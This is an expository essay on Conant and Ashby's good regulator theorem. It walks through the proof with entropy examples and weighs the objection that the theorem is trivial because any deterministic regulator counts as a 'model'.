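# The objection that the good regulator theorem is trivial

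## Conant and Ashby's theorem and its proof

The good regulator theorem is a result in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, both of the University of Illinois, published it in 1970 in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A regulator, in their sense, is anything that acts to keep some result steady while circumstances vary. Examples include a thermostat, an airport's control tower, and the part of a cow's brain that keeps the animal's blood at a constant temperature. If the title is right, none of these can regulate well without being a model of what it regulates.

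The idea spread well beyond cybernetics. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) trace it to control theory, where it is called the internal model principle, and to current cognitive science. In *Requisite Complexity*, written for *Foundational Papers in Complexity Science*, Crutchfield revisited Conant and Ashby's paper in light of later work on information and dynamics.

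Critics object that the theorem is trivial because, as they read the proof, a regulator counts as a "model" of a system whenever the system's state determines the regulator's action, and even a very bad regulator can meet that condition. Whether they are right depends on what Conant and Ashby assumed and proved.

### The question

By 1970 people were modelling many systems that they hoped to control. Conant and Ashby mention the air traffic around New York, the hormone balances of pregnant sheep and the flow of money among banking centres. The builders thought a model might help, but nobody had shown that they needed one, so a sponsor could suspect that the modelling was a waste of time and that some other method would have done as well.

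Conant already had reason to think that the connection was tighter than that. In *The Information Transfer Required in Regulatory Processes*, Conant (1969) had derived several relations between regulation and quantities of information, and concluded that regulation depends closely on the information that a regulator shares with the system it works against. In their joint paper the following year, Conant and Ashby asked whether modelling is a necessary part of regulation or just one way among many to regulate.

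Conant and Ashby thought the answer would matter to both engineers and students of the brain. An engineer who has to regulate the traffic round an airport would know to begin by building a model. Students of the brain had often suggested that it might work by modelling its surroundings, and they would know what to look for if it were proved that the brain must do so.

### States, actions and outcomes

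One of the paper's illustrations is a hunter who fires at a passing pheasant. The disturbance, D, consists of the bird's angle of approach, the wind, the light and the hunter's awkward stance. The system, S, consists of the movements of the bird and the gun, and the regulator, R, consists of the relevant variables in the hunter's brain. S and R together determine the outcome, Z, which is whether the shot hits.

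The proof needs only S, R and Z. It leaves D out, so that the regulator's action depends directly on the state of the system and not on the disturbance behind it. Each of the three is a random variable. The value of S is the state that occurs, and a fixed probability distribution p(S) gives the relative frequency of each state. The value of R is the action that the regulator takes. A function ψ, the outcome table, then gives the result for every pair of action and state:

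Z = ψ(R, S)

No chance enters at this last stage. Once the state and the action are settled, so is the outcome.

How the action depends on the state remains open. Conant and Ashby describe a regulator by its policy, p(R|S), which gives the probability of each action in each state. A policy might assign probability 1 to a single action in one state and divide the probability among several actions in another. In the proof, the policy is a complete description of the regulator, so two devices with the same policy count as the same regulator, regardless of what they are made of or how they acquired the policy.

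A small example is enough for the rest of the argument. The system has three states, which occur with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The regulator has three actions, and there are two possible outcomes, a and b.

| | s1 (probability 0.2) | s2 (probability 0.5) | s3 (probability 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | a | a | b |
| r2 | b | a | b |
| r3 | a | a | b |

The regulator's action affects the outcome only in s1, where r1 and r3 lead to a and r2 leads to b. In s2 the outcome is always a, and in s3 it is always b. Actions that give the same outcome in a given state are tied in that state, so r1 and r3 are tied in s1, and all three actions are tied in s2 and in s3.

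From p(S), the policy and the outcome table one can work out how often each outcome occurs. For an outcome z, go through the states, find the actions that lead to z there, and add up:

p(z) = Σ p(s) p(r|s), over all pairs (r, s) with ψ(r, s) = z

The outcome table and p(S) are given in advance, so the policy is the only thing that a designer can vary.

### What makes a regulator good

The paper describes several standards of success. The oldest, which Conant and Ashby took from Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950), starts from a set of good outcomes, and a regulator succeeds if the outcome always falls within that set. For the hunter, the good outcomes are those in which the shot hits the bird. Where the outcomes lie on a numerical scale, one can ask instead that their root-mean-square size be small, so that zero is the ideal result. The theorem uses neither of these. It uses the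 entropy of the outcome, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

The sum runs over all outcomes, and an outcome of probability zero contributes nothing. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. If one outcome is certain, the entropy is 0. Two equally likely outcomes give 1 bit, and four give 2 bits. For two outcomes with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is about 0.47 bits, because the result is uncertain but one can usually guess it.

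Conant and Ashby chose entropy because it applies even to outcomes that can be sorted into kinds but not measured, such as the species of fish caught in a trawl. But entropy doesn't depend on which outcomes are desirable. The entropy of the outcome is 0 at an airport where every plane lands safely, and also at one where every plane crashes. "Good" in the theorem therefore means consistent, and an optimal regulator is one that makes H(Z) as small as the outcome table and p(S) allow.

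In the example, a policy that always takes r1 in s1 produces outcome a with probability 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 and b with probability 0.3:

H(Z) = −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.88 bits

If the regulator always takes r2 in s1 instead, a and b each have probability 0.5, and the entropy is 1.00. If a fair coin decides between r1 and r2 in s1, half of that state's probability goes to each outcome, so a has probability 0.6, b has probability 0.4, and the entropy is 0.97. No policy can reduce the entropy to 0 here, since s2 always yields a and s3 always yields b.

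### The theorem

With these definitions the statement is short. The simplest optimal regulator of a system takes actions that are related to the system's states by a mapping h from S to R. In symbols,

R = h(S)

A mapping assigns exactly one action to each state, so a regulator of this kind always takes the same action in the same state, and every probability in its policy is one or zero. Two states may share an action. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system because its actions are the system's states "seen through a mapping".

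"Simplest" refers only to the policy. A regulator that alternates between two actions where either would do is, in the paper's phrase, "unnecessarily complex", even if its results are just as good. Virgo and colleagues point out that the theorem covers only good regulators without this complexity.

### The proof

Suppose there are finitely many states and actions. Then H(Z) has a minimum, because it varies continuously with the probabilities in the policy, which range over a closed and bounded set. So at least one optimal policy exists. The proof starts from such a policy and has three steps.

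**Step 1: moving probability towards the likelier of two outcomes lowers the entropy.** Conant and Ashby use this as a known property of entropy, and a little calculus confirms it. Let two outcomes have probabilities p and q, with p ≥ q > 0. Take an amount δ away from the less likely outcome and add it to the other, where δ is greater than 0 and at most q. All other outcomes keep their probabilities, so only two terms of the entropy change. Together they come to

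f(δ) = −(p + δ) log₂(p + δ) − (q − δ) log₂(q − δ)

and the slope of this function is

f′(δ) = log₂[(q − δ) / (p + δ)]

When δ is above 0, the numerator is smaller than the denominator, so the fraction is below 1 and its logarithm is negative. The entropy therefore falls as δ increases, until the less likely outcome has probability 0. If the two outcomes start out equally likely, a shift in either direction lowers the entropy.

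**Step 2: in each state, an optimal regulator produces a single outcome.** Conant and Ashby call this lemma the heart of the proof, and they argue for it by contradiction. Suppose an optimal policy gives positive probability, in some state s, to two actions, r and r′, that lead to different outcomes, z and z′. We can assume that s has positive probability, because a state that never occurs has no effect on H(Z) and can have any action.

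Now compare the total probabilities of z and z′, summed over all states. Suppose that the total for z is at least as large as the total for z′; if not, exchange the names. Change the policy only in state s, so that the regulator takes r whenever it would have taken r′. This moves probability p(s) p(r′|s) from z′ to z. The total for z′ included at least that much, so the shift is of the kind described in step 1, and H(Z) becomes strictly smaller. But the policy was assumed to be optimal, so no policy can have a lower entropy. Hence all the actions that an optimal regulator takes in a given state must lead to the same outcome.

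The coin toss in the example illustrates the lemma. Under that policy, a has a total probability of 0.6 and b has 0.4. Taking r2 in state s1 contributes 0.1 of b's probability. If the regulator always takes r1 in s1 instead, the totals become 0.7 and 0.3, and the entropy drops from 0.97 to 0.88.

Which change lowers the entropy depends on each outcome's total probability over all the states, not on which outcome is most common in one state. Suppose that the regulator takes r2 in s1 nine times out of ten, so that b is much more common than a in s1. Outcome a still has the larger total over all three states, 0.52 against 0.48, so the regulator lowers the entropy by no longer taking r2 in s1.

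**Step 3: one action per state is enough.** After step 2, an optimal policy may still mix several actions in the same state, but only actions that lead to the same outcome. In the example, a regulator that tosses a coin in s1 between r1 and r3 gets outcome a either way, and the outcome entropy is 0.88, the minimum. In each state, we can therefore pick any one of the actions the policy uses, set its probability to 1 and set the others to 0 without changing the outcome. This leaves p(Z) unchanged, and so H(Z) too. The resulting policy is still optimal and assigns exactly one action to each state, so it is the mapping h, which completes the proof.

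The choice in step 3 is arbitrary, so there can be many such mappings for the same system. The example allows 27 mappings, since there are three possible actions in each of three states. The 18 that assign r1 or r3 to s1 are optimal, whatever they assign to s2 and s3. Conant and Ashby note that a designer can limit the search for the best regulator to mappings. This leaves finitely many candidates instead of infinitely many policies, and the best mapping does as well as any policy can.

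A regulator that is both optimal and simple must be a mapping, but the converse is false. For example, a regulator that always takes r2 in s1 is also a mapping, and its entropy of 1.00 is worse than the fair coin's.

### When more than one distribution is optimal

Conant and Ashby also assumed that all optimal policies produce the same distribution p(Z). Two optimal policies might produce different distributions with the same entropy, but Conant and Ashby wrote that allowing for this "would merely complicate this proof without affecting it in any essential way". Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, likewise keeps the assumption to save work.

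The proof does not need it. Step 2 compares one optimal policy with an altered version of the same policy. Step 3 alters a policy without changing its p(Z). Neither step refers to any other optimal policy, so the distributions the others produce don't matter.

Harwood (2025), in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, reaches the same conclusion by another route, in a wider setting where the regulator may see only part of what affects the system. Harwood's argument rests on the concavity of entropy: a blend of two different distributions has more entropy than the average of their two entropies, weighted in the same proportions as the blend. Applied to Conant and Ashby's set-up, it goes as follows. Suppose that a policy mixes two actions in some state. Hold everything else fixed, and let P₁ be the distribution of outcomes that would result if the regulator always took the first action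 where it now takes either of the two. Let P₂ be the distribution if it always took the second. The actual distribution is a blend of these,

p(Z) = t P₁ + (1 − t) P₂

where t is the first action's share of the mixture, somewhere between 0 and 1. By concavity,

H(Z) ≥ t H(P₁) + (1 − t) H(P₂)

and the inequality is strict unless P₁ and P₂ are the same.

If one distribution has lower entropy, say P₁, then the right-hand side is already greater than H(P₁), so the regulator would do better to drop the second action. Conant and Ashby wished to avoid the case where the two entropies are equal but the distributions differ. Either action alone is then equally good, but any mixture of them is strictly worse. In the remaining case, P₁ and P₂ are the same distribution, which with a fixed outcome table happens only when the two actions tie. Mixing does no harm there, and step 3 removes it.

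Changing the numbers in the example produces the troublesome case, in which the optimal p(Z) is not unique. Suppose s1 still has probability 0.2, but s2 and s3 have probability 0.4 each. If the regulator takes r1 in s1, the outcomes a and b have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4; if it takes r2, they have probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. Both distributions have the minimum entropy, 0.97. Choosing between r1 and r2 with a fair coin gives each outcome probability 0.5, with an entropy of 1.00. The theorem still holds, because every optimal policy produces a single outcome in s1, although that outcome can now be either a or b.

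### How the mapping depends on p(S)

When the goal is to minimize entropy, the best action in a state can depend on the probabilities of the other states. Suppose the probabilities of s2 and s3 in the original example are exchanged, so that s2 has 0.3 and s3 has 0.5. The outcome table and the probability of s1 stay the same, but the best action in s1 changes from r1 to r2. Choosing r1 now gives a and b equal probabilities and an entropy of 1.00, while choosing r2 adds the 0.2 from s1 to the 0.5 from s3 and gives an entropy of 0.88.

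| Probabilities of s1, s2, s3 | H(Z) if s1 leads to a | H(Z) if s1 leads to b | H(Z) with a fair coin between r1 and r2 | Best outcome in s1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 | a |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.97 | b |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 | a or b |

The regulator lowers the entropy by adding probability to whichever outcome is already common, and which outcome that is depends on the other states. So the mapping h depends on both the outcome table and p(S).

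The best action in one state can also depend on the action taken in another. Wentworth points this out and contrasts it with the more familiar problem of maximizing the average score, where each outcome has a fixed value and the best action for each input can be chosen separately. For example, a regulator might face two equally likely states and be able to produce either a or b in each. The entropy is 0 if it produces the same outcome in both states, and 1 bit, the maximum, if it produces a in one and b in the other.

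Conant and Ashby allow for changing conditions in their closing comments on the theorem. If the system's statistics drift slowly, the theorem applies to any period over which p(S) is roughly constant, and the best mapping changes from one period to the next as p(S) does. No such adjustment is necessary if the same outcome is available in every state, because a regulator can then produce it every time. The mapping that does so has an entropy of 0 whatever the probabilities of the states.

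## The case that a good regulator must be a model

The proof yields a mapping from states to actions. Getting from there to the title requires accepting that a regulator is a model of a system if its actions are a mapping of the system's states. Conant and Ashby argued for this step before they stated the theorem. They had found regulation easy to define, because every attempt led to one of a few closely related forms, but their attempts to define "model" didn't converge this way.

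### From a cathedral to a subway map

They began with something that everyone would call a model, a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral. Each point of the cathedral has three coordinates, and the replica multiplies all three by the same small number k:

y₁ = kx₁, y₂ = kx₂, y₃ = kx₃

A scale model multiplies every length by the same factor k, so if k is about one hundredth, a tower 100 metres high becomes about one metre high. In a relief model of Switzerland, k may differ between directions, because the makers often exaggerate the heights. An aerial photograph drops a dimension but keeps the proportions, and Mercator's projection distorts the proportions too. On a subway map the distances and directions may all be wrong, and only the connections between stations are right. Some "maps" are even more abstract, and only a mathematician could describe them.

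Models that run in time also range gradually from clear cases to less clear ones. An electric current through a network of conductors can follow the flow of underground water in Arizona as it happens. A model sailing boat is less straightforward, because it doesn't behave in proportion to the full-sized boat and a more complex rule is needed to relate the two. Conant and Ashby could find no natural boundary between model and non-model in either series.

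A subway map leaves out nearly everything about the tunnels, but people still accept it as a model of the network. A critic who thinks that a mapping from states to actions preserves too little to be a model should therefore say how much would be enough. Still, the lack of a sharp boundary doesn't make every example in the series a model, just as some people are bald even though no single hair separates a bald head from a full one.

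### Candidate definitions

Mathematicians have a precise notion of shared structure, and Conant and Ashby considered whether it could settle the matter. It comes from the theory of groups, which are sets with a well-behaved operation for combining two elements into a third. A mapping h from one group to another is a homomorphism if it makes no difference whether one combines two elements and then applies h, or applies h to each and then combines the results:

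h(x ∗ y) = h(x) ∘ h(y)

The logarithm is a familiar homomorphism, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. It is also an isomorphism, because each real number is the logarithm of exactly one positive number.

Hartmanis and Stearns had extended the idea to machines in *Algebraic Structure Theory of Sequential Machines* (1966). A machine in their sense has internal states, inputs and outputs. A function δ gives its next state from its present state and input, and a function λ gives its output. Another machine, with functions δ′ and λ′, is a homomorphism of it if there are mappings h₁ for the states, h₂ for the inputs and h₃ for the outputs such that, for every state s and input i,

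h₁(δ(s, i)) = δ′(h₁(s), h₂(i))

h₃(λ(s, i)) = λ′(h₁(s), h₂(i))

A counter steps through 0, 1, 2, 3 and back to 0 as someone presses a button, and a lamp goes on or off each time someone presses its switch. The mapping h₁ sends odd counts to "on" and even counts to "off". Pressing the button at 3 takes the counter to 0, which h₁ maps to "off". Applying h₁ before the press gives the same result, because 3 maps to "on" and pressing the switch then turns the lamp off. The lamp's changes match the counter's at every step, but its state shows only whether the count is odd or even.

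If this were the only reasonable definition, the theorem would have had to meet it. Conant and Ashby went on to list several others. One of them merges h₁ and h₂ into a single mapping on pairs of states and inputs, so that the translation of a state can depend on the input that comes with it. Another ignores the internal states and treats each machine as a black box, known only by the function from its inputs to its outputs. If those functions are μ and μ′, the second box is a homomorphism of the first when

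μ′(h(i)) = h(μ(i))

for every input i. A box can also be the decoder of another: given the other's output, it returns the original input. They counted that as an isomorphism, even though a decoder undoes what the other box does and doesn't imitate it.

They also relaxed the definition of isomorphism between two relations step by step. They first allowed two different mappings instead of one, then allowed looser relations instead of mappings, and finally replaced "is equal to" with "is contained in". The result had the same form as Sommerhoff's condition for good regulation, which is that the outcome is always good. So a successful regulator already has some structural relation to the system, though a very weak one. This is perhaps the most suggestive step in their survey, but it required weakening the definition three times.

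### The definition they adopted

For the theorem they chose a version of the black-box definition. Suppose that the system and the regulator both receive an input i, such as a disturbance. The system responds with the state σ(i) and the regulator with the action ρ(i). The regulator is a model of the system if there is a mapping h such that, for every input,

ρ(i) = h(σ(i))

The system and the regulator receive the same input, so the mapping doesn't have to translate it. The mapping only has to turn the system's response into the regulator's.

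An airport with two runways can illustrate the definition:

| Disturbance, i | State of the airport, σ(i) | Action of the control tower, ρ(i) |
|---|---|---|
| none | both runways open | use both runways |
| snowdrift on the north runway | north runway closed | send all planes to the south runway |
| broken-down plane on the north runway | north runway closed | send all planes to the south runway |
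| ice everywhere | both runways closed | divert all planes |

The tower counts as a model of the airport because the airport's state determines the tower's action. It would not count if it diverted planes when a breakdown closed the north runway but used the south runway when a snowdrift closed it, because a mapping h from states to actions can give only one action for "north runway closed". In general, a suitable h exists exactly when the regulator responds the same way to any two inputs that put the system in the same state. The regulator may also take the same action in different states.

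The proof does not mention inputs, so the theorem also covers a regulator that a disturbance affects only through the system. Conant and Ashby thought the modelling was stronger when the regulator receives the disturbance directly, because the regulator and the system then respond to the same events, and the regulator's responses are a translation of the system's. When the regulator receives information only from the system, its actions are only translations of the system's states.

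### The charge of truth by definition

Conant and Ashby anticipated the objection. They wrote that, with so many definitions to choose from, it might seem that one could make "practically any assertion one likes", including the title of their paper, and then make it true by adjusting the definitions. They answered briefly that they believed they had found one case "sufficiently a whole to be worth special statement".

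Conant and Ashby define a model without mentioning success, and an optimal regulator without mentioning mappings, so the theorem connects two properties that aren't connected by definition. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player whose moves the opponent can predict will lose, so the best strategy is to choose at random. Conant and Ashby described the system as the regulator's "opponent", and if their regulator had needed to be unpredictable in this way, no mapping would have been optimal. But their regulator acts on a state that has already occurred, and its policy doesn't change how often each state occurs. Under these conditions choosing at random never helps, which is a fact about regulation that doesn't depend on how "model" is defined. A critic can accept this fact and still object to calling the mapping a model.

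### Searching among mappings

The most practical use Conant and Ashby claimed for the theorem was in design, where it limits the search for the best regulator to mappings. With n states and m actions, a policy assigns each state a list of m probabilities that add up to 1, which leaves n(m − 1) numbers that can vary continuously. A mapping assigns each state a single action, so there are only mⁿ mappings.

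| States, n | Actions, m | Probabilities free to vary | Mappings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 27 |
| 10 | 4 | 30 | 1,048,576 |
| 20 | 5 | 80 | about 95 trillion |

With two states and two actions, every policy can be drawn as a point in a square. The horizontal axis is the probability of taking r1 in s1, and the vertical axis is the probability of taking r1 in s2. The four mappings are the corners of the square, and by the theorem the designer needs to compare only those.

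The search is finite but can still take a long time. A computer checking a million mappings a second would need about three years for the last row of the table. Tied actions are interchangeable, so the designer can shorten the search further by choosing only among the outcomes available in each state. In the three-state example from the proof, this reduces the 27 mappings to two cases.

The designer then has to fill in a table with one action for each state. Doing this well requires knowing which outcomes the actions lead to and, in many cases, how often the states occur. Conant and Ashby thought the theorem's main effect was to make modelling a requirement rather than an option. They argued that anyone who succeeds has built a sufficiently similar model, even if nobody set out to and it "simply developed as the regulator was improved". On this view, air traffic controllers who spend decades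 adding a new rule after every mishap are building a model of the airport.

### The key and the lock

Daniel Scholten defended the theorem in *Every Good Key Must Be a Model of the Lock It Opens* (2010). He argued that if behaviour overcomes an obstacle reliably enough, one can read the behaviour as a representation of the obstacle.

A key is a good example because it looks nothing like a lock and nobody cuts one to describe a lock, yet its shape contains information about the parts that keep the lock closed. In an ordinary pin lock, the key turns only if it lifts each pin to the right height, and a longer pin needs a deeper cut in the key. A locksmith who has only the key can therefore work out the lengths of the pins and set up another lock that the same key will open.

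The same reasoning applies to regulators. A regulator that succeeds once may have been lucky. But if it succeeds in every state, and no single action would work in all of them, its actions must differ where the states require it. This holds even when the steady result is useless. Scholten's example, repeated in the LessWrong forum post *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, is a thermostat that almost always brings a room to 350°F. If that thermostat responds to the weather outside, it has to match its heating to the weather as carefully as one that keeps the room comfortable.

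*The Law of Requisite Knowledge*, which cites Heylighen's work from 1992, treats Conant and Ashby's result as equivalent to the claim that a regulator must know which action to select. Without that knowledge, a regulator would have to try actions blindly, however many it had available. If one action in ten works in each state, a random choice succeeds a tenth of the time. The more varied the disturbances and the actions, the more the regulator has to know. This argument strongly supports the claim that regulation takes knowledge of some kind. It gives weaker support to the claim that the knowledge is about the system, since a list of what to do in each state can be complete without explaining why the actions work.

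Some current supporters expect more detail from the mapping than the theorem provides. In *A “Good” Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025) apply the theorem to autonomous systems that learn. They suggest that such systems might use a compressed representation of their surroundings, and that one-to-one mappings between regulator and system would preserve enough variety to match every possible outcome. But the theorem's mapping, h, need not be one-to-one, and may send any number of states to the same action as long as the outcomes don't get worse.

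Scholten's defence also needs an observer to interpret the regulator. Virgo and colleagues include this observer in their theory. The observer interprets a system as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to what it senses. This gives them a richer notion of a model than a mapping, and a theorem that applies more widely. In return, they accept that the observer imposes the model from outside and that the model may be trivial.

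### Reading the system from the regulator

If one grants that a mapping of this kind is a model, someone who knows h can learn about the system by watching the regulator. In the three-state example, where the states have probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, one optimal mapping assigns r1 to s1 and s2, and r2 to s3. An observer who sees r2 knows that the state is s3. If the observer sees r1, the state is s1 or s2, with probabilities 0.2/0.7 and 0.5/0.7, or about 0.29 and 0.71.

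Unnecessary randomness would make the regulator's action a less reliable guide to the system's state. A regulator that tosses a coin between r1 and r2 in s2, where all actions tie, is still optimal. But r2 now occurs together with s2 with probability 0.25 and with s3 with probability 0.3, so an observer who sees r2 can give s3 a probability of only about 0.55. In this case the simpler regulator, which doesn't toss a coin, is also the better record of the system's state.

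An optimal regulator's behavior in one state can reveal something about how common other states are. In the same example, the best action in s1 depends on whether s2 or s3 is more common. An observer who knows the outcome table and sees an optimal regulator produce outcome a in s1 can therefore infer that s2 is at least as common as s3.

An action reveals less about the system's state when more states share it, and the inference about s2 and s3 requires knowing that the regulator is optimal. Conant and Ashby's definition of a model doesn't limit how many states can share an action or require the regulator to be optimal.

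## The case that the theorem is trivial

Conant and Ashby's definition of a model requires only that the regulator's action be a function of the system's state. The definition sets no condition on the outcome, so a bad regulator can meet it as easily as a good one.

In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani explains how triviality objections work. A critic finds cases that satisfy a proposed definition of a concept, such as computation or representation, but that the concept should not cover. Supporters of the definition can then replace it, abandon the concept, or accept that the concept covers much more than they thought.

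Some critics also call the theorem trivial because it follows almost at once from familiar mathematics. This is a separate complaint, since the difficulty of a proof doesn't determine whether its conclusion is useful.

### 256 models, four of them good

Suppose that a dial has four positions, numbered 0 to 3. The system sets the dial to one of them, each with probability 1/4. The regulator then turns the dial forward by 0, 1, 2 or 3 positions, and after position 3 the dial comes round to 0 again. The outcome is the final position:

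Z = (S + R) mod 4

Here "mod 4" means the remainder after division by 4. If the dial starts at 3 and the regulator turns it by 2, the sum is 5 and the dial ends at 1.

From any starting position, the four possible turns lead to four different final positions. Choosing a turn for each starting position therefore amounts to choosing a final position for each, and there are 4⁴ = 256 ways to do it. How evenly a mapping spreads the four starting positions over the final positions determines the entropy:

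| Final positions | Example: turns from 0, 1, 2 and 3 | Number of mappings | H(Z) in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| all the same | 0, 3, 2, 1 | 4 | 0 |
| three the same, one different | 0, 3, 2, 2 | 48 | 0.81 |
| two pairs | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 36 | 1 |
| one pair, the other two different | 0, 3, 3, 3 | 144 | 1.5 |
| all different | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 24 | 2 |

The four mappings in the top row hold the dial at a single final position, so they are optimal. The 24 in the bottom row leave the final position as random as possible, so a regulator that turned the dial by a random amount would do no worse. But all 256 mappings are functions of the state, so all of them are models of the system.

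Another regulator might return the dial to 0 nine times out of ten, whatever the starting position, and turn it one position too far the rest of the time. Its outcome entropy is 0.47 bits, which is better than that of 252 of the 256 mappings. It still isn't a model, because its action in a given state varies. In this example, then, the definition separates regulators that involve chance from those that don't, regardless of how well they regulate.

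A defender can answer that Conant and Ashby argued only that good regulators are models, not that models are good regulators, and that a necessary condition can be worth knowing even if many bad regulators also satisfy it. But a necessary condition is informative only if some candidates fail it, and every deterministic regulator satisfies this one. An engineer who connects the dial's four starting positions to four turns without any thought has already built a "model", and could avoid building one only by adding a source of randomness. The title is therefore little help to someone designing a deterministic device.

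### The identity regulator and the constant regulator

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth calls this notion of a model "rather silly" and gives the example of a regulator that copies the state it receives. Even if the system is very complicated, the regulator doesn't need to know how it works, because the proof assumes the regulator receives the state as an input.

On the dial, the identity regulator turns by 0, 1, 2 and 3 from positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 respectively. The final positions are 0, 2, 0 and 2, and their entropy is 1 bit. Suppose instead that the regulator's turn counts forward from 0 and the system's setting counts backward, so that the outcome is (R − S) mod 4. The identity regulator then holds the outcome at 0 every time. Its performance has gone from mediocre to perfect although neither the regulator nor its relation to the state has changed, so the relation that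 makes it a model cannot be what makes it a good regulator.

The identity regulator preserves every detail of the state, so someone who thinks of a model as a record might accept it as one. Wentworth objects that it requires no inference. People who build models usually have to reconstruct a system's variables or structure from partial information, which is unnecessary when the regulator already has the state.

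In a reply to a reader under the same post, Wentworth adds that the theorem is trivial in some of the setups Conant and Ashby applied it to, such as feedback control, where the regulator gets information about the disturbance only through the system. If the regulator is deterministic and its only input is the system's state, its action must be a function of that state, whether or not the action is optimal.

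The constant regulator is the opposite extreme. It takes the same action in every state, which makes it a function of the state in the way that f(x) = 5 is a function of x. The mutual information I(R;S), which measures how much the action reveals about the state, is 0 bits for this regulator and 2 bits, the maximum, for the identity regulator on the dial. So a regulator that counts as a model may carry complete information about the system or none.

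A constant regulator is a poor choice for the dial, but it is optimal whenever some action gives the same outcome in every state, since the outcome's entropy is then 0. Thobani describes a golfer who can point the putter anywhere between 60 and 120 degrees, on ground that always slopes the ball into the hole. The hole's location is the state and the putter's angle is the action. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is an optimal regulator and a function of the hole's location, but Thobani sees no interesting sense in which it models that location. A constant regulator can be optimal even when the outcome varies. In the three-state example from the proof, always taking r1 gives the minimum entropy of 0.88 bits.

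In a comment under *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Alex Turner describes a city whose streets tend to fill with garbage. A regulator that tries to prevent this succeeds only some of the time, depending on factors outside its control. If it does nothing, the streets are always full of garbage. That outcome is perfectly predictable, so by Conant and Ashby's standard the idle regulator is both optimal and a model of the city.

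These cases are a problem for defenders of the theorem who value a model because it lets us learn about the system by looking at the regulator. In *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024), Harwood accepts that an optimal regulator's action sometimes carries information about the state, for example when the regulator takes a different action in each state. But Harwood doesn't think it sensible to call the regulator a model when its action is the same in every state.

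### Mappings between bare sets

Conant and Ashby claim in their abstract that the best and simplest regulator must be "isomorphic with the system being regulated". An isomorphism sounds like much more than a function, and a mapping that had to preserve a system's structure could well deserve to be called a model.

A homomorphism must preserve structure, so the requirement is more demanding when there is more structure to preserve. In the proof, the states form a bare set. Unlike a group or a machine, this set has no operation, order, distances or rule for which state comes next. A mapping between two bare sets has no structure to preserve, so every function between them is a homomorphism.

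Requiring a function to preserve structure rules out most functions from the counter to the lamp. The counter has four states and the lamp has two, so there are 2⁴ = 16 functions from counts to lamp positions. All 16 qualify if each count only has to correspond to some lamp position. If the function must also represent how the counter moves, pressing the button has to correspond to pressing the switch, so consecutive counts must map to opposite lamp positions. Only two functions do this. One maps even counts to "off" and odd counts to "on", and the other does the reverse.

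The states in the proof have probabilities, but these do not supply the missing structure. The probability of an action is the total probability of the states that map to it. Every mapping preserves probabilities in this sense, so requiring a mapping to preserve them excludes nothing.

Jonas Moss, in *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* (2022), makes a similar complaint about the definition that Conant and Ashby adopted, ρ(i) = h(σ(i)). They call this relation a type of isomorphism, but it holds between a constant function and any function. Moss concludes that the relation lacks the transitivity an isomorphism should have. It is transitive, because a function of a function of the state is still a function of the state, but it isn't symmetric. A constant action is a function of the state, but one can't recover the state from it.

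Moss also separates two claims that the word "isomorphic" makes easy to confuse. If R = h(S), someone who knows the state and h can calculate the action, but the regulator may not need the state to arrive at it. The fixed putter, for example, points at 63 degrees without anyone locating the hole.

Requiring a true isomorphism would not connect modeling with successful regulation either. Between sets with no added structure, an isomorphism is any mapping that gives each state its own action and uses every action. The identity regulator on the dial is such a mapping, but it still leaves 1 bit of entropy.

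### An optimum at a corner

Turner's comment also challenges the theorem's value as a discovery about regulation, which a defender could still claim after giving up the word "model". Turner reads the theorem as showing roughly that a deterministic optimal policy exists, and considers even that reading too generous because the policy is optimal only at reducing entropy. A short argument supports Turner's reading without needing Conant and Ashby's lemma or any notion of a model.

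A regulator can blend two policies by tossing a coin, possibly a biased one, before each state occurs to decide which policy to follow. The resulting distribution of outcomes blends the two policies' distributions in proportion to the coin's probabilities. Because entropy is concave, the blend's entropy is at least the weighted average of the two original entropies.

Every policy is a blend of mappings. To see this, imagine that the regulator draws an action for each state in advance, using the probabilities in its policy, and then acts on whichever draw the actual state calls for. The set of draws is a mapping. The chance of drawing a particular mapping h is the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions in it:

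w(h) = p(h(s₁)|s₁) × p(h(s₂)|s₂) × … × p(h(sₙ)|sₙ)

These weights add up to 1. If H_h is the outcome entropy when the regulator always follows h, concavity gives

H(Z) ≥ Σ w(h) H_h

where the sum runs over all mappings. An average can't be lower than its lowest member. So for any policy, at least one of the mappings in the blend has an outcome entropy as low as the policy's own, and some mapping must be optimal.

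Geometrically, the policies form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners, like a cube but possibly in many dimensions. The mappings are its corners. Entropy bulges upward between the corners, so at least one corner always has the lowest entropy. For the dial, the polytope has 12 dimensions and 256 corners. The regulator that turns the dial completely at random is at the centre, with an entropy of 2 bits. The average over the corners is 1.32 bits, and the lowest corners have an entropy of 0.

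The same reasoning applies to expected utility, where each outcome has a fixed value u(Z) and the regulator tries to make the average value as large as possible:

E[u(Z)] = Σ p(s) p(r|s) u(ψ(r, s))

A policy's expected utility is a sum over all states and actions, in which each of the policy's probabilities appears only as a multiplier. The expected utility of a randomized policy is therefore the weighted average of the expected utilities of the deterministic mappings it mixes. At least one of those mappings does at least as well as the average, so some deterministic mapping is optimal. The argument also works if chance helps to determine the outcome after the regulator has acted, a case that Conant and Ashby's proof doesn't cover.

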